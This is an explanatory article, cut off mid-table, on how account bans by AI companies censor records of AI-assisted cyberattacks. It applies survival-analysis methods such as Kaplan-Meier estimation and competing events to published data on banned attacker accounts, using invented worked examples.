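# How account bans distort estimates of how far AI-assisted attackers get

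## Attack stages, account bans and censored records

Companies that sell access to AI models forbid customers to use them for cyberattacks, and they usually ban the accounts of those they catch. They keep the requests the attacker had already sent, and much of what AI companies publish about how attackers use their models is based on these records. The records cover only attackers who were caught, and each record stops at that point. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) counts only 54 attackers using AI to spread inside a victim's network, among 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned. The number may be low because few attackers get that far, or because Anthropic stopped most of them sooner.

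Medical statisticians have long faced the same problem with patients who drop out of a study, or die of something else, before the outcome of interest occurs. Most of the terms needed to describe banned accounts come from survival analysis, the field that studies the time until an event happens.

### The stages of an attack

An attack on an organisation's computers usually takes several steps, called attack stages. The attacker first prepares by choosing a target and writing or buying malware. They then gain initial access, which means control of a first machine, often by fooling an employee. From there they move to other machines in the same network, which is called lateral movement, and at some point take what they came for, often data.

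The best-known list of stages in a fixed order comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, objected that traditional incident response assumes a successful intrusion, and proposed studying the whole sequence of an attack as a "kill chain". Its seven phases, as listed in Packt's *What is an Intrusion Kill Chain?*, are reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (the link through which the attacker steers an infected machine) and actions on objectives. The chain is useful for identifying which stage an attack has reached. But it is linear, and a course page from Portland State University's *Adversary Models* points out that it misses attackers who circle back or work on several phases at once. It also has no separate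 phase for lateral movement.

ATT&CK is finer-grained. It is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began in 2013. Its main units are tactics, which are attackers' aims, and techniques, which are their methods. For example, MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* classes getting credentials as a tactic and dumping them from the operating system as a technique that serves it. The first public release, in May 2015, had 9 tactics and 96 techniques. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks alone, including new entries for attacks that use AI. MITRE's staff draw mostly on public incident reports, but Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) concede in *MITRE ATT&CK* that the vast majority of incidents never become public. An entry is therefore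 good evidence that attackers use a technique, but it doesn't reliably show how often they use it.

ATT&CK tactics "are unordered and may not all occur in a single intrusion", in MITRE's words, because attackers change their goals as they go. MITRE's usual chart can look like a timeline because it sets the tactics out in columns, with reconnaissance at the left and damage to the victim at the right. Strom and colleagues describe tactics as tags, and one technique can carry several. The attacker's aim determines the tag, regardless of when the action happens. An attacker may schedule a task on a machine to survive a restart or to gain higher permissions, which fall under different tactics. Deleting files counts as evasion if the attacker is covering tracks and as impact if the aim is to destroy.

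MITRE also changes its ATT&CK tactics over time. Collecting data and exfiltrating it were once a single tactic, which MITRE later separated. It added the Impact tactic only in 2019, and in April 2026 it split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). An analyst who counts tactics per attacker can therefore get different counts in different years for attackers who behave identically. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) sorts more than thirty ways of diagramming attacks by whether they represent time and order, and a bare list of ATT&CK tags represents neither.

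To describe an attacker's progression, an analyst needs dates and must decide which stages count as further along. Part of the order is fixed, because someone must compromise a machine before an attacker can move on from it. But an attacker may buy access to that machine from another criminal and only then start using an AI model, so the company's record starts in the middle of the attack.

### Three accounts on a timeline

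This example uses three invented accounts, A, B and C, and all its dates and numbers are illustrative. Each attacker sends a first malicious request on day 0 and does all the work of the attack through the account for as long as it stays open, which is much simpler than what happens in real attacks. An analyst reads all three files on day 30 to learn about lateral movement.

| Account | What happens | What the analyst knows about lateral movement |
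|---|---|---|
| A | Starts writing malware on day 2. The company bans the account on day 6. | It had not happened by day 6. After that, nothing. |
| B | Gains a first machine on day 9 and moves to a second on day 14. The company bans the account on day 15. | It happened on day 14. |
| C | Builds fake login pages from day 3 and gives up on day 12. No ban. | It had not happened by day 30. The account has been silent for 18 days. |

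The *event* is what the analyst wants to time, here the first lateral movement. B's file is complete for this event because the ban came a day after it. If the event were data theft instead, B's file would end too soon, as A's does. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) tells researchers to state the event, and when observation starts and finishes, before doing anything else.

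A's file is *right-censored*, meaning the record stops before the analyst has seen the event, so only a minimum time to the event is known, in this case six days. The file would be identical whether the attacker carried on with another company's model and reached a second machine on day 10 or lost interest the same afternoon. Recording A as "no lateral movement" treats six days of observation as if they were thirty. Dropping records like A's also distorts estimates. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) simulated 1,000 people with a true median time to the event of 25, under conditions that censor about 31% of the records. Dropping the censored people gave an estimated median of about 22, because people with long times are the most likely to be censored.

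A technician who replaces a part before it breaks never learns when it would have broken. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life*, a 2026 review, treats preventive maintenance as a regular source of right-censoring. This is perhaps the closest of the standard examples to an account ban, since in both cases someone intervenes to prevent the event the analyst wants to time.

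C differs because the attacker has given up, so there is no later lateral movement to miss. Giving up is a *competing event*, an outcome that prevents the event of interest from happening. Alligon and colleagues contrast this with censoring, after which the event may still occur unseen. But the analyst sees only eighteen days without a request, which could also be a pause. An analyst who cannot tell the two apart has to treat C as censored on day 30.

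That uncertainty affects both the *risk set*, the accounts still under observation that have not yet had the event, and the *hazard*, the rate at which the event happens among accounts that have not yet had it. On day 5 the risk set is A, B and C. By day 14 A has left it. If the analyst keeps C in, B's move on that day is one event among two accounts, and the estimated hazard for the day is 1/2. If the analyst concludes that C's attacker has quit, B's move is one event among one account, and the estimate is 1. Three accounts are too few for a useful estimate, but even with more accounts, the estimate would still depend on which ones the analyst keeps in the risk set.

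So far the analyst has had all three files. Suppose the company releases only the accounts it has banned. The analyst still has A and B, one of them cut short, but C is missing. This is *truncation*, which means that cases are missing from the data altogether because of when or whether something happened to them. The French registry of immune deficiencies that Alligon and colleagues work with is truncated too, because patients who die before diagnosis never enter it.

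A cutoff date also leaves some attackers out of the record. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) considers people who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in that group only by dying in less than 16 days, and someone who fell ill on 31 March only by dying in less than 5. The sample therefore makes the time from symptoms to death look shorter than it was. Similarly, a sample of accounts banned by a given date over-represents quick bans and omits attackers who stayed hidden for months. Those attackers may have got a long way. The sample also omits people like C, who gave up before anyone noticed them and mostly did not get far. Truncation can make late stages look either rarer or more common than they were, depending on the mix of missing attackers.

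### Three quantities under one name

"How many attackers get as far as lateral movement?" can mean at least three things.

The *observed share* is the fraction of recorded accounts seen using AI for a given stage. It measures what people ask the model for, so anyone deciding which requests a company's filters should look for can use it with little adjustment.

*Progression with bans* is the chance that an attacker reaches a given stage under the platform's actual enforcement. It is the right measure for judging how well enforcement works. *Progression without bans* is the chance that an attacker would reach that stage if no ban intervened. It is the right measure for judging how dangerous attackers would be if, for example, they ran a model on their own hardware, where there is no account to close.

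A's ban plays a different part in each of the last two. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, worked this out for medical trials, where a man who dies of heart disease can no longer die of prostate cancer. Leave out their symbol for the treatment, and let Y<sub>t</sub> be 1 if the attacker has reached lateral movement by day t and 0 if not. Progression with bans is then

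Pr[Y<sub>t</sub> = 1],

and progression without bans is

Pr[Y<sub>t</sub><sup>d=0</sup> = 1],

where d=0 stands for an imagined world in which the competing event, here the ban, never happens. For the first formula A's outcome is fully known. The ban came, the attacker did not get there, and Y stays at 0 for good. For the second, A's outcome after day 6 is unknown, and the same ban is a censoring event. Young and colleagues conclude that whether to call something censoring depends on which quantity the researcher has chosen, and the long dispute over whether competing events "are" censoring mostly dissolves once the choice is explicit.

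Unlike death, which rules out every later event, a ban closes an account but leaves the attacker at large. A ban is therefore a true competing event only if the event being studied is lateral movement with the help of that account, and progression with bans has to be read in that sense. Eliminating bans is easier to define than eliminating deaths from other causes, which Young and colleagues worry nobody can explain how to do. A company could stop banning people, though one would still have to specify whether its model goes on refusing individual requests.

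The gap between the two kinds of progression can be large. Alligon and colleagues cite a comparison of patients after stem-cell transplants in which the five-year probability of relapse was 0.515 when the researchers treated deaths as censoring and 0.316 when they treated them as competing events. Alligon and colleagues call the higher figure a plain mistake, and it is one if read as an estimate of how many patients will actually relapse. On the framework of Young and colleagues, it could also, under strong assumptions, estimate how many would relapse if nobody died first.

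Suppose there are 100 attackers, 40 of whom would reach lateral movement if left alone; this invented population illustrates all three quantities. The company bans 70 during preparation, regardless of how far each would have got. Of the 30 who remain, 12 reach lateral movement and 18 give up unnoticed. The company later catches 6 of the 12, so it holds files on 76 banned accounts, 6 of which show lateral movement. If the company is slower and bans only 20 during preparation, 32 of the remaining 80 reach lateral movement and 48 give up. It again catches half of those who reach lateral movement, so it holds files on 36 banned accounts, 16 of which show lateral movement.

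| Quantity | 70 banned in preparation | 20 banned in preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 8% (6 of 76) | 44% (16 of 36) |
| Progression with bans | 12% | 32% |
| Progression without bans | 40% | 40% |

The attackers are the same in both columns, but the observed share is more than five times as high in the second. The basic bias in records of banned accounts is that early bans make late stages look rare, whether or not the attackers would have reached them. The 70 files that end in preparation would look the same whether all or none of those attackers had been on their way to a second machine.

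The observed share is not a safe minimum for progression without bans. In the second column, the observed share is 44%, while the share without bans is 40%. The 48 attackers who gave up never entered the files, so the observed share overstates how successful the whole group was. The example also leaves out a complication, because its company bans people at random. Real companies respond to what an attacker is doing, so the timing of a ban may depend on how close the attacker was to the next stage. Statisticians call this informative censoring.

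## Reading the records of banned accounts as they stand

The simplest way to treat a ban is to ignore it. An analyst counts how many banned accounts used AI for each attack stage and publishes the shares as a description of those accounts only, without estimating what the attackers did afterwards or would have done without the ban. Guru and colleagues treat their 832 accounts this way. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study from the American telecoms company, does the same and drew on most of the same accounts. Neither compares this approach with one that corrects for bans, but there are good reasons to leave the shares uncorrected.

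### From banned account to stage count

Anthropic banned the 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence staff. They are a subset of the accounts it investigated and banned that year, because Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail about the malicious activity to match against ATT&CK. This rule may favour accounts that stayed open longer.

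They summarized the activity on each account, extracted the techniques described in each summary, and matched these to version 18 of ATT&CK, the current version at the time. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 distinct techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK. Any step that a summary leaves out is missing from these counts.

Guru and colleagues most likely recorded each technique once per account, however often the attacker used it, so an observation is probably not a single request. The average of 16.7 observations per account is very close to the 16 distinct techniques used by the median account. If so, an attacker who used one method to reach fifty machines would add a single observation to the total for lateral movement.

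Each account also has a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points are for the threat, based on how clear the attacker's intent is, how skilled they seem, how they try to avoid detection and any other intelligence about them. Anthropic's model Claude grades the skill from the attacker's prompts and use of tools. Another 35 points depend on how much the model could help with the requested harm and on the interface, with programmatic access and coding agents scoring highest. The last 30 are for actual or potential impact.

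Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. One of their examples is an attacker who has built working malware but has no known victim. Multiplication would give this account a zero, but addition keeps the points for intent and for the model's help. That suits banned accounts, because a ban may come before there is a victim. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also can't measure how far an attacker has progressed.

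### What the accounts used AI for

Writing malware was the most common specific use, and lateral movement was among the rarest.

| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences (a whole ATT&CK tactic) | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Obfuscating files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
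| Injecting code into legitimate processes | 30.3% |
| Privilege escalation and impact | 22.5% |
| Lateral movement (a whole ATT&CK tactic) | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Lateral movement also makes up 0.7% of observations, or roughly 97 of the 13,873. This is lower than the 6.5% because the 6.5% is a share of accounts, while the 0.7% is a share of all the techniques observed on them. Accounts have nearly 17 observations each on average, so even a technique recorded once for every account would make up only 6% of observations. Malware development, if recorded once for each of 560 accounts, would make up about 4%. Quoting 0.7% as the share of attackers who used AI for lateral movement understates that share by a factor of nine.

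Each tactic's share of observations also depends on how finely MITRE divides it into techniques. Guru and colleagues count 64 techniques under Defense Evasion, 32 of which appear in their data, so one account can add many observations to that tactic. MITRE's April 2026 split would change these shares.

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models more early in an attack than late. Lateral movement, privilege escalation, exfiltration and impact together account for 8.7% of observations, less than defense evasion alone, and this pattern was stable over the year.

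They also conclude that AI use is shifting toward later stages of attacks. Between the first and second halves of the year, account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. They call this a "subtle directional shift", and the median of 16 techniques stayed the same.

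The shift became more prominent as others retold it. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, includes the use of AI in later stages in the first of its three main conclusions. ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers* then opens with criminals using AI to make their attacks more effective, "particularly in the later, more complex stages". It also reports that only 7% of the accounts used AI for lateral movement.

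Verizon's figures come from an earlier version of the dataset, which covered 793 attackers and, according to Guru and colleagues, 11 months. Anthropic had taken enforcement action against all of them, and all had left enough behaviour to analyse. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Fewer than 1%, or at most seven attackers, had a high or critical risk score. The medians of 15 and 16 are not independent evidence, because they come from largely the same accounts.

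For each technique, Verizon's analysts counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue that use it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known example or none, so most of the help went to methods that defenders have seen many times. Among the techniques for gaining initial access, phishing made up 44% and exploiting software vulnerabilities 32%.

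### The case for leaving the shares uncorrected

The observed shares require no assumption about unrecorded activity. Guru and colleagues may have tagged some accounts wrongly, but anyone who reread the same files could find the mistakes. Estimating progression without bans, however, requires an assumption about what banned attackers would have done next, which can't be confirmed from the files.

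Accounts that Anthropic banned during preparation can stay in the count for lateral movement, as long as the question is about the account and not the attacker. Apart from errors in the summary, it is known that these accounts had not used Claude for lateral movement, and they never will because they are closed. In Verizon's ordinary breach data, analysts treat an unknown detail of a breach as unmeasured and leave it out of the sample size. That rule would exclude the banned accounts only if the question were about the attacker, since whether the attacker went on to lateral movement is unknown.

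Someone designing a company's filters usually needs to know what happens on the account. Filters have to handle the requests people send, whatever later becomes of the attack, so correcting for bans could mislead the designer. In the invented example of 100 attackers, 40 would have reached lateral movement if nobody had stopped them. A filter on that platform would never receive lateral movement requests from most of those 40, because the company keeps banning people during preparation.

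The counts also help in choosing which requests should raise an alarm. Common requests make poor warning signs, since Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts used defence evasion and targeted phishing at about the same rate. Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used AI for it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that gap may come from the scoring itself, which gives lateral movement one of the highest risk weights. Guru and colleagues found that the ranking hardly changes without the points for technical skill, but they report no similar check for the choice of techniques.

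Anthropic was able to act on these results without knowing how far the banned attackers would have got. It expanded its classifiers to catch techniques associated with high scores, and it now blocks some requests on its most capable models, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft.

A ban can only reduce the activity on an account's record, so at least 54 of these 832 accounts would have used AI for lateral movement if Anthropic had banned nobody. That minimum applies only to these accounts, because Anthropic had to notice attackers before it could ban them. If its safeguards are better at spotting malware than other requests, malware writers will be over-represented.

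Ransomware was present in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's report. In an appendix, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns that this figure covers only attacks that succeeded, that someone noticed, and that reached Verizon's contributors with enough detail, so it doesn't mean that an organisation has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack. Likewise, 6.5% is a share of the accounts that Anthropic noticed, banned and could describe well enough to tag.

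### Inferences that go beyond description

Guru and colleagues write that attackers are much less likely to use a model for real-time decisions "once they've gotten inside a target network". The denominator for this claim should be the number of attackers who got inside, not all 832. If, for illustration, only 60 of the 832 had got inside a network before their bans, including all 54 who used AI for lateral movement, then 90% of those who could have used AI this way did so. If 500 had got inside, the share would be 11%, which would suggest that most preferred other tools or had no need to move. The study does not report how many got inside, so the low count fits early bans and a lack of interest in using AI at that stage equally well.

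The median of 16 techniques doesn't rule out early interruption, because an attacker could use that many in an afternoon or over several months. A single program can involve several techniques. One that steals files, for example, may also obfuscate its own code and switch off security tools. Attackers with coding agents can also work very fast, and 80% of the accounts used Anthropic's agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an intrusion in which criminals went from one stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

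The number of techniques an attacker used does not show how far the attacker got. The espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and its AI agent used stolen credentials to move through a victim's cloud systems. The group has the maximum risk score of 100, but its 30 techniques across 13 tactics are comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts have more than 30 techniques.

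The tags don't reliably show how far an attacker got because, as Verizon notes, they cover both writing code for a technique and having the model carry it out. This probably explains why more than half of the accounts have the tag for collecting data from a local system, which an attacker can do only after compromising a machine. Someone who asks for a program to copy victims' files can get the tag before compromising any machine. The same ambiguity weakens the claim that AI use is moving to later stages of attacks. Guru and colleagues say that the techniques on the rise imply that the attacker is already in the network, but an attacker can ask for an account discovery script weeks before breaking in.

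Even if every tag stood for a real action on a victim's network, a change in enforcement could produce the same shift. In the invented example of 100 attackers, slower bans raised the share of banned accounts that had reached lateral movement from 8% (6 of 76) to 44% (16 of 36), with the same attackers in both cases. The second figure can exceed the 40% of attackers who would have reached it without bans because those who gave up unnoticed are not among the banned accounts. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in accounts at medium risk or above, from 33% to 56%. The changes in techniques need the same caution, particularly because they are small. The study also describes the 8.9% as a rise in occurrences without giving the number of accounts in each half of the year. An increase in accounts could explain a rise in account discovery, but not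 the fall in phishing over the same period.

The later cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and novel and says they are not typical. They therefore provide no new share to compare with the 6.5%. They do show that some attackers want AI's help late in an attack. GTG-20006, a group Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI at every point in its operations, including to move through networks and to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

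Anthropic also concludes that AI now carries out work inside a victim's network for attackers who once lacked the knowledge to do it. To support the claim that skill matters less, it reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. These counts show that unskilled attackers ask for help with many things. The analysts would need a comparison group without AI to show that it took these attackers further than they could have gone before, but every attacker in the study used AI.

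Phishing is the largest category of AI-assisted initial access, yet its share of the breaches in Verizon's separate incident data has barely moved in recent years. Verizon's analysts tentatively suggest that AI may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations they cover, though they note that their data excludes fraud against individuals. Even so, the comparison shows that the number of requests can be a poor guide to the number of successful attacks.

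### What a correction would need

In the same report, Verizon's analysts also use survival analysis to measure how long organisations take to fix security flaws. For cloud accounts with a missing or badly configured second login check, half of the flaws were resolved after about a month, and roughly 32% remained at the end of the curve. The analysts could calculate this because they had resolution times. Guru and colleagues published no comparable dates for the 832 accounts, and four items are missing.

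| Missing item | Why a correction needs it |
|---|---|
| First activity on the account | It starts the clock. Without it, nobody can tell how long Anthropic could observe the attacker. |
| Date of each stage | It shows which accounts had not yet reached a stage on a given day, and in what order each attacker worked. |
| Date of the ban | It shows when the record stops, and so separates an attacker who had two days from one who had two months. |
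| Reason for the ban | It helps show whether the company acted because the attacker was close to the next stage. |

The study's format leaves out timing, as two of the invented accounts from the earlier timeline show. Account A would have a tag for malware development, and account B would have tags for initial access and lateral movement. A's entry would not show whether the ban came on day 6 or day 60, and B's would not show whether the attacker took two hours or two weeks to reach a second machine. Anthropic must have had at least one date for each account, because Guru and colleagues sorted the accounts by half-year.

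Dates alone would still not be enough, because the reason for the ban also matters. If the company banned A because a filter caught the first piece of malware, the timing is weak evidence of how close A was to reaching a second machine. It is much stronger evidence if an investigator closed the account after seeing A prepare to break into a particular company's network.

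## Estimating how far attackers would have gone without a ban

If Anthropic released those dates, an analyst could try to estimate how far attackers would have progressed without bans. The standard method, which is routine in medical research, treats each ban as right-censoring. A banned account contributes data for the days it was open, and after that the analyst infers its progress from the accounts still open. But this requires assuming that banned attackers would have progressed at the same rate as those who kept their accounts.

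### From the risk set to a product

Suppose the analyst wants the chance that an attacker gets through ten days without any lateral movement. Most accounts may have closed by day 10, so a direct count won't work, but the analyst can take the days one at a time. An attacker with no lateral movement by the end of day 10 had none on day 1, then none on day 2, and so on. Let T be the day of the first lateral movement if no ban intervenes, and S(t) the chance that T is later than day t. Then

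S(10) = Pr[T > 1] × Pr[T > 2 | T > 1] × ... × Pr[T > 10 | T > 9],

where the upright bar means "given that". Each factor concerns a single day, so the analyst can estimate it from the accounts that were open on that day. If the risk set on day t contains n<sub>t</sub> accounts and d<sub>t</sub> of them move laterally, the estimated hazard is d<sub>t</sub>/n<sub>t</sub>, and the estimated chance of getting through the day is 1 − d<sub>t</sub>/n<sub>t</sub>. Multiplying the daily chances gives

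Ŝ(t) = (1 − d<sub>1</sub>/n<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − d<sub>2</sub>/n<sub>2</sub>) × ... × (1 − d<sub>t</sub>/n<sub>t</sub>).

A day without lateral movement has a factor of 1, so it doesn't change the product. An account banned on day 6 is included in the risk sets for days 1 to 6 but not in later ones.

This is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which Kaplan and Meier (1958) called the product-limit estimate in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*. They wrote of "deaths" and "losses", but a death could be any event, such as the failure of a vacuum tube. They found that Bohmer had proposed the same estimate in 1912. They proved that, of all possible distributions of event times, this one makes the observed records most probable, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the shape of the curve beforehand.

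Kaplan and Meier give an example of how short records can improve an estimate. Someone tests 100 items for two years and another 1,000 for only one year. In the first year, 70 of the 100 fail, and 750 of the 1,000. Of the 30 items left in the smaller group, 15 fail in the second year. Across both groups, 280 of 1,100 items, or 25.5%, survive the first year, and half of those still on test survive the second, so the estimated two-year survival rate is 12.7%. A tester who threw out the 250 items that were still working when their test stopped after a year would count 15 survivors among 850 and report 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd. The larger group contains no information about the second year, but it makes the first-year estimate much more precise. Similarly, an account banned during preparation helps to establish how often attackers move laterally in the first few days.

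### Ten accounts

This invented example has ten accounts. The company has records of every malicious account from its first request, so the data are not truncated, and no attacker gives up. The company bans seven accounts before any lateral movement, on days 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12. The other three attackers first move laterally on days 4, 7 and 10.

| Day | What happens | Accounts in the risk set | Factor | Estimated share with no lateral movement yet |
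|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | One ban each day | 10, then 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | One attacker moves laterally | 8 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 5 and 6 | One ban each day | 7, then 6 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 7 | One attacker moves laterally | 5 | 4/5 | 0.70 |
| 8 and 9 | One ban each day | 4, then 3 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 10 | One attacker moves laterally | 2 | 1/2 | 0.35 |
| 12 | One ban | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |

The observed share of attackers who moved laterally is 3 of 10, or 30%. If the company had banned nobody, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share who would not have moved laterally by day 10 is 7/8 × 4/5 × 1/2 = 0.35, so an estimated 65% would have.

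The two figures differ because they treat the seven banned accounts differently. If all seven had stayed open past day 10 without lateral movement, the formula would give 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 = 7/10, so progression would be 30%, the same as the observed share. An analyst who reads the 30% as progression without bans therefore assumes that none of the banned attackers would have moved laterally by day 10.

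Another calculation gives the same 65% and shows more clearly how the estimate treats banned accounts. Each of the ten accounts starts with a weight of 1. Whenever the company bans one, its weight is split equally among the accounts still in the risk set. After the first two bans, each of the eight remaining accounts has a weight of 1.25, so the attacker who moves laterally on day 4 counts as 1.25 attackers. The next two bans raise the weight of each of the five remaining accounts to 1.75, and another two raise the weight of each of the last two accounts to 3.5. The three attackers who moved laterally therefore count as 1.25 + 1.75 + 3.5 = 6.5 attackers out of ten. More than half of that total comes from the one who moved on day 10.

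The standard error shows how fragile this is. Kaplan and Meier give an approximate variance, very close to one that Greenwood had derived earlier for actuarial tables:

Var[Ŝ(t)] ≈ Ŝ(t)² × Σ d/(n(n − d)),

where the sum runs over the days on which someone moved laterally. For the ten accounts it is 0.35² × (1/56 + 1/20 + 1/2), or about 0.07, and the standard error is the square root of that, about 0.26. Day 10 alone supplies 88% of the sum, because only two accounts were left in the risk set. The usual 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, would run from 13% to well over 100%. No share can exceed 100%, so the approximation has broken down, but the data plainly rule out very little. Kaplan and Meier also suggest working out an effective sample size, which is the number of complete records that would give the same variance. Here it is 3.3.

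Moving a single ban can change the estimate a lot, even if every attacker behaves the same. If the company had closed the last account on day 9 instead of day 12, the attacker who moved laterally on day 10 would have been the only one in the risk set, and the estimate would rise from 65% to 100%. If the company had instead delayed the day 9 ban until day 11, three accounts would have been in the risk set on day 10, and the estimate would fall to 53%. With 832 accounts, the early part of the curve would be much steadier, but the end could still depend on a handful of accounts if the company usually bans people within days.

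After day 12 no account is left. Kaplan and Meier leave the curve undefined beyond that point, except that it must lie between zero and its last value. An analyst can therefore say only that progression by day 30 is between an estimated 65% and 100%.

Kaplan and Meier also assume that the starting event is observed for every record. For an account, this could be the first malicious request, but the attacker may already have spent a week on the attack with another company's model. The formula allows for late entry, so an analyst who measures time from the start of the attack can add this account to the risk set on day 8. But the company would have to know about the earlier week. Attackers who moved laterally during such a week would also never enter the risk set.

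### Days, stages and recorded traits

The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses nothing but times. If the company also knows something about the attackers, such as how skilled they seem or whether they use a coding agent, an analyst can let the hazard depend on it. A common way is the discrete-time hazard model, which divides time into steps and defines the hazard for each step as

h<sub>t</sub>(x) = Pr[T = t | T ≥ t, X = x],

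where X stands for the recorded traits. The usual form is a logistic regression,

log(h<sub>t</sub>/(1 − h<sub>t</sub>)) = α<sub>t</sub> + βx.

The term α<sub>t</sub> sets the general level of the hazard at step t, and β measures how much a trait raises or lowers it. To fit the model, the analyst writes one row for each day an account spends in the risk set, and marks the row 1 if the attacker first moved laterally that day and 0 if not. An account banned on day 6 without lateral movement contributes six rows marked 0. The ten accounts make 66 rows, three of them marked 1. The analyst then multiplies the values of 1 − h<sub>t</sub> from the fitted model, as before. If the model has a separate α for each day and no traits, the result is again the Kaplan-Meier estimate.

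Ten accounts are too few to fit a separate α for each day. The simplest alternative is to assume the same hazard every day, 3/66 or about 4.5%. This puts progression by day 10 at 37%, compared with 65% from Kaplan-Meier on the same records. The two methods nearly agree up to day 9 (34% with the constant hazard and 30% with Kaplan-Meier). Almost all of the gap comes from day 10, when the Kaplan-Meier factor is 1/2 and the constant-hazard factor is 0.95. The choice of smoothing can therefore shift the estimate by about one standard error, even before considering whether the bans bias it.

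The steps can also be attack stages. This suits attack records, because it is often easier to establish that an attacker reached a first machine than to establish when. The hazard for a stage is then the chance that an attacker who has reached it goes on to the next. For example, if half of the attackers in preparation gain initial access and 40% of those move laterally, 20% reach lateral movement. The analyst has to put the stages in order first, because ATT&CK does not.

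Coarse steps lose information, because a ban in the middle of a step leaves its outcome unknown. Kaplan and Meier discuss the case where a researcher has only the totals for an interval, with n records at the start, d events and c losses. If every event came before every loss, the chance of getting through the interval without the event is (n − d)/n. If every loss came first, it is (n − c − d)/(n − c). A conventional compromise subtracts half the losses from n. Take the first ten days of the ten accounts as one interval, with three lateral movements (events) and six bans (losses). The estimated chance of progression is then 30% on the first formula, 75% on the second and 43% on the compromise, while the day-by-day record gives 65%. If a company published only the number of bans and advances at each stage, analysts would be left with a range about as wide as 30% to 75%.

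### The independent-censoring assumption

All of these estimates of progression without bans require independent censoring. Let C be the day of the ban. The assumption is that on every day t

Pr[T = t | T ≥ t, C ≥ t] = Pr[T = t | T ≥ t].

The left side is the hazard among attackers who have not yet moved laterally and still have their accounts. The right side is the hazard, in a world without bans, among all attackers who would not yet have moved laterally, including those the company has already banned. If the two are equal, the attackers with open accounts are a fair sample of that larger group. Kaplan and Meier start from a stronger condition, that T and C are independent, and warn that it "deserves careful scrutiny" in practice.

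The assumption can hold even if the company bans most of its attackers and bans them early. If it banned accounts at random, the censoring would be independent however many it banned. The assumption fails if the banned attackers had better or worse prospects than those who remained. If investigators tend to close an account just before its owner reaches a second machine, the slower attackers remain and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if filters mostly catch clumsy beginners, because the better attackers remain. Finding out which of these happens in practice would take data on actual bans.

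Collecting more accounts does not show whether bans are independent of how far attackers would have gone. Kaplan and Meier point out that if a researcher knows only each record's time and whether it ended in a death or a loss, a model with independent losses will always fit, but so will many models in which the losses depend on the deaths. A company with a million banned accounts could draw a very smooth curve with a tiny standard error and still be badly wrong.

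What can help is another recorded trait. Kaplan and Meier recommend looking for an auxiliary variable that makes deaths and losses more nearly independent within groups than in the whole sample. In the notation above, the weaker assumption is

Pr[T = t | T ≥ t, C ≥ t, X] = Pr[T = t | T ≥ t, X].

Bans can fall more heavily on some kinds of attacker than on others without biasing the estimate, as long as banned attackers would have progressed at the same rate as unbanned attackers with the same recorded traits.

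Even then, the records come from a platform where attackers know they may lose their accounts. Some may hurry as a result, and others may hold back their most revealing requests. The analyst uses their recorded pace to estimate how far they would have gone without bans, but they might have behaved differently without that threat, and adding recorded traits to the analysis does not correct for this.

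### When bans fall on some attackers sooner

A hypothetical population of 50 capable attackers and 50 novices shows how large the error can be. Without bans, 80% of the capable attackers (40) and 10% of the novices (5) would reach lateral movement, so overall progression would be 45%. The company bans 50 of the 100 before anyone has moved laterally and leaves the rest alone. In one version, its filters catch mostly novices, and in the other, its investigators concentrate on capable attackers.

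| | Early bans remove 10 capable attackers and 40 novices | Early bans remove 40 capable attackers and 10 novices |
|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers left, and how many advance | 40, of whom 32 | 10, of whom 8 |
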